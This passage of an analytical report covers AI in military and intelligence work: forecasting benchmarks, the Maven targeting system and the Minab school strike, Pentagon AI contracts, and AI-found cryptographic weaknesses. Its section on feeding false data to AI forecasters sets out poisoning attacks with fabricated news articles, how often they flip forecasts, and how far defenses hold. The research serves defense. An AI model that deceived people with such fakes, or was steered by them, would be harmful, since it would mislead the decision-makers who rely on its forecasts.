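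A state would want to hide more than which model it uses, because the advice also depends on the country and the wording of the prompt. The eight models chose nuclear threats or attacks about 10% of the time when the United States was making the decision, compared with 31% when North Korea was. A rival that knows the model but not its instructions, its data or how often the commander follows its advice may predict decisions badly, and may be overconfident because it has the right model.

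A state can also recover from this kind of leak more easily than from the loss of a software flaw. If it knows about the leak, it can switch to another model or rewrite the instructions within days. Some states might even want rivals to know how their AI behaves. A government whose AI always recommends retaliation could advertise this to deter an attack, but one whose AI tends to give way has good reason to keep that secret.

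The Air Force has been open about the DASH experiments, which it ran at an unclassified site so that companies and allies could take part. But it did not name the companies behind the tools in DASH-3 or explain why in its public accounts. The companies may simply have wanted to avoid bad publicity. An officer on the program told Henley that the Air Force designed the system to let it move successful tools to classified networks, where outsiders will find it much harder to learn which ones commanders use.

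## Tests of AI in forecasting and intelligence analysis

Commanders choose plans partly by guessing what the enemy will do, and governments employ intelligence analysts to improve those guesses. Many of the analysts' judgments are too vague to check, but anyone can later check a forecast with a probability and a deadline. Forecasting is therefore a convenient test of AI in assessment and warning, the stages of intelligence work that depend most on judgment.

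### How researchers score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst estimates a 70% chance that a neighbor's troops will cross the border by June 30, and another estimates 90%.

| Forecast | Score if the troops cross | Score if they don't |
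|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The bolder analyst gets a better score if the troops cross and a much worse one if they don't. On average, exaggerating worsens the score. An analyst who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse 0.25 by saying 90%, the same as always answering 50%. Luck can decide the score on a single question, so researchers average scores over many questions.

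### AI against expert forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a language model that searches the news and then estimates the probability of an event. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that when Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a live tournament, it did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. The same paper says Halawi and colleagues (2024) came close to the accuracy of a human crowd with a system that combined news searches with structured reasoning.

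Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, are a harder standard. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. After runs in October 2025, the superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute predicted in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would catch up around November 2026. But in July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from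 superforecasters.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. *Not So Fast*, a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the first problem by collecting new human forecasts. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A negative score means the professionals did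 better. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome to which the professionals gave 80%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent to 80% from the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
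| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |

The remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance, although nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions.

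### Questions that nobody has already answered

Standard forecasting questions often come with a good forecast already supplied. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the current price, which works as the crowd's probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices the forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

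Intelligence agencies rarely have such a market price, because there is no busy public market on questions like whether a rival's general staff has secretly ordered more ammunition. The best AI systems gather their own evidence, so they would depend less on a price than the simple models do, but their results on public questions may overstate how well they would do on secret ones.

Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival would attack if they cut off its oil. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts quoted in November thought AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

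Forecasts of AI progress have been particularly inaccurate. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single 5% event is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. A state that relies on such forecasts may therefore underestimate its rival's AI.

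### Many small questions and a few rare events

AI may change intelligence work more through its low price than through its accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question, one so minor that few agencies would assign a linguist to it.

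On this scale, small gains in accuracy can also save a lot of money. Suppose an army sends out 10,000 convoys a year. An ambush costs $1 million, and the army can avoid it by taking a longer route, whose extra cost is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. It takes the longer route whenever the extra cost is less than the expected loss from an ambush. The average loss from imperfect forecasts is then half the Brier score times $1 million per convoy. An improvement of 0.015, the gain made by the best models on ForecastBench in the year to October 2025, would save $7,500 per convoy, or $75 million a year.

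The same average is a poor measure of how well an analyst warns of a surprise attack. Suppose an agency watches a border for 1,000 weeks and the enemy attacks in two of them. An analyst who always says 0% scores 0.0020. A far better analyst identifies 22 dangerous weeks, which include both attacks. She gives each of those weeks 9% and the rest 0%, and scores 0.0018. The difference is tiny, but only the second analyst gave the government a chance to prepare. However, 20 of her 22 warnings were false alarms, and a government that mobilized its army each time might soon ignore them.

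In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two older models whether deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level during a 30-day period. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o always predicted that they would not. It was right 96% of the time but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used recent casualty figures predicted all five, with 17 false alarms. GPT-4o had been given only the country and the dates. When Nemkova added recent counts of violent events, it predicted three of the five. A current model that could search the news might do much better.

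More capable models can make worse long-range forecasts when rapid growth stops. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 29 models data from the early weeks of 1,339 historical measles seasons in American states. The more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse twenty weeks ahead, because they expected rapid growth to continue and set their highest estimates too high. Yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem. A military buildup can also grow quickly and then stop, although Merrill and colleagues did not test one.

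### Feeding false data to an AI analyst

An adversary can mislead an AI forecaster by publishing false information for it to read, without breaking into the system. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, had an AI write a fake news article for each of 491 questions about share prices, sports, politics and the economy. Of the forecasts that had disagreed with the fake article, 74–82% switched to its side after the model read it. A genuine article placed in the same position changed about a third as many forecasts.

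A fake article can only mislead a forecaster that finds it, and careful research makes this more likely. On questions about share prices, a system that searched once found the fake article in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems that run many searches, and these found it in about 90% of runs. On political questions, one of the two systems reversed 63% of its forecasts that had opposed the article, and the other reversed 74%.

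These searches covered only a few thousand passages of news at a time, which made the fakes easier to find than they would be on the open web. But Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, got a similar result when they tested small open models on 500 questions with an archive of 17.4 million articles. The search retrieved their fakes 84% of the time. One fake article flipped 56% of the forecasts it was meant to flip, compared with about 12% that flipped by chance when they ran the same forecaster twice. Five fakes per question worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. Labeling an article with the name of a major news agency instead of an obscure website made almost no difference.

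Models are not yet good at detecting this kind of deception. Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fakes, but also 46% of the genuine passages. If one article in 1,000 is fake, someone would have to check about 460 false alarms to find it. The models did much better when asked to pick the one fake among five passages, and were right 94% of the time.

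An adversary can also change one figure in a genuine article, which is harder for a filter to catch than an invented event, or report the same invented event from several angles. In one test, the AI forecaster's chance of finding at least one version rose from 25% to 59% when there were four such versions, but did not rise when there were four similar copies. If the forecaster relies on prediction markets, an adversary with enough money could try to move the price. An adversary can also stage something real, such as moving empty trucks toward a border, so that honest journalists report it.

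Zhang and Stadie tested two defenses. In one, a second model removes suspicious passages. In the other, separate runs of the forecaster each read a different part of the news and the system reports the median forecast, so a single fake affects only one run. Together the defenses withstood four fake articles but failed against sixteen, which a state could easily publish. They also discarded 39% of the genuine news. An intelligence agency has some protection because it controls its own archive and has sources the public lacks, but its enemies try to deceive those sources too.

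The agency might not notice the damage by checking its forecasting record. In the experiment, average accuracy barely changed because the fakes pushed some forecasts toward the truth and others away from it. An adversary planning an invasion could also corrupt only the forecast about the invasion and leave thousands of others alone.

### The foreign policy evaluation gap

Most of these tests use questions about elections, sports or share prices, and few resemble a secret decision about war. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018 and found 12 papers that test AI on foreign policy or something close to it. Five used real-world tasks, including the simulated crises of Rivera and colleagues and of Lamparth and colleagues. The other seven used games such as Diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania screened titles and abstracts,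 so they may have missed some papers.

They argue that states have strategic reasons to hide the tasks they give AI, the data it uses and the standards they judge it by. A rival who saw the test questions would learn what the government worries about. The data could expose a spy or an intercepted radio link, and the standards would show which mistakes the government is willing to accept. The companies that supply the models also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about failures. As a result, outsiders are least able to examine the most consequential uses.

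Governments may have good classified tests, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge. They could even have better material than academics do. Forecasting startups improve their systems by giving them snapshots of old news and asking about later events, and an agency could do the same with decades of secret files. But secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. Zhang and Stadie could rebuild two commercial systems and expose their weakness because the developers had published descriptions of them. Nobody outside a government can do this for a classified system. Outsiders also can't tell how many allied governments use the same model. If several do, their agreement about a threat is weaker evidence than it seems.

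### When a rival learns of the forecast

A forecast of an enemy's choices may become less accurate once the enemy has read it, unlike a forecast of the weather. Suppose a rival's fleet can pass through a northern or a southern strait, and a navy can guard only one. By guessing, the navy meets the fleet half the time. An AI that predicts the route correctly 80% of the time raises that to 80%. But once the rival learns that its routes are predictable, it can choose by tossing a coin, like Fearon's general, and the navy is back at 50%. The whole gain from better forecasting therefore depends on keeping it secret from the rival. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a related problem in financial markets, where published forecasts can change the outcomes they predict.

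A rival could test its plans on a commercial forecasting service, as it could with a commander's AI adviser, and change its visible preparations until the forecast is wrong. Keeping a better forecasting model secret would not prevent this for long if others are close behind. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialized forecasters by about six months. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen said he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. A forecast based on intercepted messages is harder to reproduce, so an agency's private data may need more protection than its model.

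Sometimes a government gains more by revealing a forecast than by keeping it secret. If it announces that it expects an attack next week, the attacker loses surprise and may call the attack off. The forecast then looks like a mistake. An 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 when nothing happens, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A government that uses its warnings to prevent attacks can therefore have a worse forecasting record than one that ignores them.

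## Military and intelligence systems in use

Armed forces and spy agencies already use general-purpose models for some of the work that researchers have tested in experiments. The public learns about this from officials' statements, contracts, and anonymous sources in the press. Officials have reasons to describe successes, and contracts record what a company promised, which may differ from what it delivered. Anonymous sources may know more, but readers can't judge their motives.

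### How the Maven Smart System works

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, software that the US military uses to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a detailed account, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. A strike on a missile launcher might go like this:

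1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.
2. A computer-vision model, a narrow AI trained on labeled images, draws a yellow box around the launcher.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the launcher, using limits such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
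5. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models came later. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Officers can now question the system in ordinary language. A former technology chief of the program said that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. During the 2026 war with Iran, the system suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarized by The Decoder.

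The general-purpose model depends partly on what the narrow ones detect. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

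### Users, staff and speed

Most published figures about Maven cover its number of users and its speed. The figures below come from CSIS, Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 20,000 in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026, over 100,000 in September 2026 | Press reports, then a senior Pentagon official |
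| Staff | About 20 people matched a team of more than 2,000 | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–24 |
| Speed of targeting | 10 times as fast with computer vision, and a further 5 times with language models | An anonymous official quoted in a book |
| Output | 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | The head of a US intelligence agency, at a Palantir conference |
| Targets struck in Iran | 13,000 in 38 days | The White House and the Pentagon |

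The staff figure compares an exercise with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sensors and networks improved greatly in the twenty years between them, so not all of the difference is due to Maven. The figure also covers only the targeting team, not the people elsewhere who maintain the intelligence databases.

Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before this kind of software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. Software that gathered all the data instantly would make them about 33 times as fast. If the two speedups in the table multiply, the combined speedup is a factor of 50. These figures are loose and come from different people, but if they are roughly right, people now also spend less time on the analysis itself.

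At 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven could produce 13,000 in 13 hours. The United States took 38 days to strike that many targets, an average of about 340 a day. The main limit was probably something other than the speed of finding targets, such as aircraft, munitions or the time people needed to check each target. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military is much better at using data for tactical tasks than for supplying a war that lasts months.

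### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defense targets among the 13,000 targets. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). By September, Stanley was crediting Maven with helping to strike all 13,000 targets and calling the result "magic on the battlefield."

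A count of targets doesn't show how many of them mattered, how quickly Iran could repair the damage, or how many the United States would have hit without Maven. To measure Maven's effect, someone would have to compare similar units with and without it. The Pentagon could have tried this comparison as it extended Maven to new commands, but it has cited none in support of its claims.

The people who praise Maven also benefit from its reputation. Palantir sells it, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related system. Even so, military staff probably do work much faster with one map than with the eight or nine separate systems that Stanley says they used before.

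The Pentagon has shown Maven in public videos, so it evidently expects the software to keep working once an enemy knows about it. An enemy would learn more from a list of the objects that Maven fails to recognize, or of the 179 data sources. In the debate about secrecy, Maven's speed is like the tank, which remains useful after it is disclosed, while its blind spots are more like the flaw in the radar program, which has to be kept secret.

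### The Minab school and other civilian deaths

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that a wall had separated the two since at least 2016 and that the school had its own website.

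The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the fullest accounts come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

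Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to look for old or inconsistent intelligence.

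Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials blamed people, not AI, for the strike. It explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the school was a fixed site already in the database. Klare, however, describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself.

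These accounts can be reconciled. People made the false entry and failed to correct it, but they had less reason to check for old data themselves if they thought the software was doing so. Researchers call this automation bias. Better software might also have caught the mistake. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps.

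Faster targeting can also cause more errors even if staff are just as careful. If they misidentify one target in 500, a campaign against 1,300 targets will include two or three such mistakes, and one against 13,000 will include about 26.

A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four months after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. Iran already knows where the missiles fell, but withholding the findings could still protect details of how the United States builds target lists. It could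 also spare officials embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

AI's part in earlier attacks stayed hidden for years. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

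Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found an increase in civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the government still classifies which strikes used it and other things may have changed at the same time. But it counts against the assumption that better detection automatically protects civilians.

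### Frontier models on military networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, its digital and AI office announced (CDAO, 2025). The researcher Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that by early 2026 the government had committed only $2 million, or 1% of the maximum, under OpenAI's contract.

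Anthropic was the first frontier company on the classified networks, but it soon fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The company wanted to keep contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed any lawful use and declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was illegal, but a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

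On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to use the technology of eight other companies on classified networks, among them Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and that it had finished replacing them in Maven months earlier. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He gave no test results, and he was defending his side of the dispute.

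Michael's remarks revealed to rivals which models Maven's users were using, which could help an enemy rehearse a crisis. The Pentagon may think this risk is small, or that it matters less than winning a public argument with a supplier. The speed of the change supports the idea that a military can recover from this kind of leak by switching models, although the change took months.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a system for unclassified work by more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In May 2026 the Pentagon said that 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in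 a letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had offered only usage figures as evidence of success (Warren, 2026). Use per person was also modest, since even 90 million prompts would average about 70 each, or three a week.

In Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), the Pentagon says its personnel are cutting many tasks "from months to days." But an anonymous US official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home let them do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil couldn't read email and the official couldn't build agents. This is one person's experience, and the official's inability to build agents is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands of agents unless the Pentagon counts very simple tools or only some users can build them.

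### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with the four companies and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and what they expect future models to do. In return, they could receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

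One purpose was to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. The military evidently expects AI companies to know about important capabilities before it does, which rarely happened with stealth aircraft or codebreaking machines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

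A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company place its engineers with military commands, including in settings that support combat. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section and the descriptions of products it later added to the contracts. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so readers can't tell how much of the missing text would help an enemy rather than a competitor.

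*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document containing a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates." A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final agreement doesn't include that request. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI supplied one.

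### Training models on classified data

A model on a classified network can read a secret report to answer a question, but it doesn't learn from it. In March 2026 a US defense official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon planned to let companies train versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would take place in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would own the data and would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

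Training a model on surveillance reports or battlefield assessments changes its weights, so the finished model might repeat facts from those documents. The weights would then need the same protection as the documents. A user might also extract information he was not cleared to read, which conflicts with the need-to-know rule. On the other hand, a rival that rehearsed a crisis with the commercial version would get less reliable results, because the military's version would have learned from different data.

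The report of the plan comes from one anonymous official, but a later public statement is consistent with it. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the Pentagon can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and called computing power one of its biggest challenges. He was asking Congress to fund government-owned data centers under a program called AI Arsenal. A shortage of secure computers may therefore delay the most secret models more than a shortage of good models does.

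### Intelligence agencies

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had produced an intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) notes that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft assessments, check findings and look for trends, while people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. In one year, the agency tested 300 AI projects in areas such as translation and data processing.

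Nobody outside the government knows what the report was about, whether it was right or whether anyone acted on it. Producing a report without human involvement is also much easier than producing one that a president should believe. The number of projects is hard to interpret without knowing how many worked.

The CIA has reorganized its technology offices and made offensive cyber operations a core mission. Its director, John Ratcliffe, cited operations in Venezuela and the Middle East as examples of what technology can do, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). CSIS mentions press reports that US forces used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026, but these reports do not establish how much Claude contributed. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Ratcliffe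 as saying the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also changing to adopt AI, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon had promised that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services under their agreement. Poulson found that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, whose commander usually also runs the NSA. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025.

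### China's military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published nothing comparable to the American figures on Maven. Outsiders rely mainly on doctrine, research papers, patents and public requests for bids. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon," and PLA writers describe a future in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, command and the control of weapons. Such doctrine, like the American promise of an enduring AI advantage, is evidence of what an army wants.

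Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and related buyers published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies without declared state ownership. The PLA therefore depends partly on private suppliers, as the Pentagon does.

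Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download. A tender shows that a unit wanted to buy something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers use it. The American contracts have the same weakness, but the American evidence also includes official statements and reports from a war. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

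Some Chinese claims about speed are as striking as the American ones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is less than 5 milliseconds per scenario, too little time for a language model to reason about each one in turn. The system must have assessed many at once or used simpler software for most of the work. The researchers also had an interest in impressing military customers, and their result is not evidence that any military uses the system.

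The PLA has also explored intelligence uses. In 2024 researchers, including some from its Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions built on an early version of Meta's Llama model. They did not say whether any unit used it. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future described a Chinese military patent application for training a language model on several kinds of intelligence data, which resembles the Pentagon's plan of March 2026.

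The American agreements of 2026 weaken Generous and colleagues' argument that China was ahead in bringing its companies' models into defense work, but the public record is too incomplete to show which military now uses AI better. The PLA can also download DeepSeek or Llama and run it on its own computers, which would leave no procurement record.

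## The 2026 cryptography discoveries as a case of secrecy

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which helped them decide what to reveal. Outsiders know the weaknesses exist but not how they work. The case shows how a government and its suppliers handle an AI discovery whose value to spies depends on secrecy.

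### Why breaking encryption is valuable, and for how long

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An agency that can break an encryption method can read whatever it intercepts from anyone who uses that method, without recruiting a spy or hacking into a computer. A few methods protect most internet traffic, so a weakness in one could expose banks, ministries and armies in many countries. Software makers use related methods to prove that their updates are genuine, and an agency that could break those might send its target a fake update.

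A target that learns of the weakness can switch to another method, and the agency then cannot read its new messages, but it can still read old messages it has recorded. Suppose an embassy sends 1,000 cables a month, a rival records them all, and the embassy switches methods after a year. If the rival obtains the attack later, it can still read the 12,000 cables sent before the switch. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this practice of recording messages to decrypt later "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it.

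A large quantum computer could break the older methods, so governments had begun replacing them before the AI discoveries. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses mathematics thought to resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, published its post-quantum standards in 2024.

### The sequence of events

- **Summer.** The Trump administration and the leading AI companies began private talks, as VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work.
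- **October and November.** Anthropic put its research on hold in October and Google in November, according to a Reuters report that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30.
- **December 2.** The NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect encryption now in use. It also issued a calmer joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Eight technology companies supported the call.
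- **December 5.** Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted, that each had separately found weaknesses.
- **December 6.** Axios described the summer talks. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for some AI researchers and a first look at what they find.

A different discovery confused the public discussion. In November, Anthropic told an invitation-only meeting of cryptographers about a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* recounts that the news leaked over a holiday weekend, and people feared for online banking. Anthropic published the work on November 30. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, the attack would need a quantum computer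 and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and faster attacks already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning are unrelated to this attack.

### What is known about the weaknesses

The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so anyone with the right idea could have used them before 2026. They also say NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

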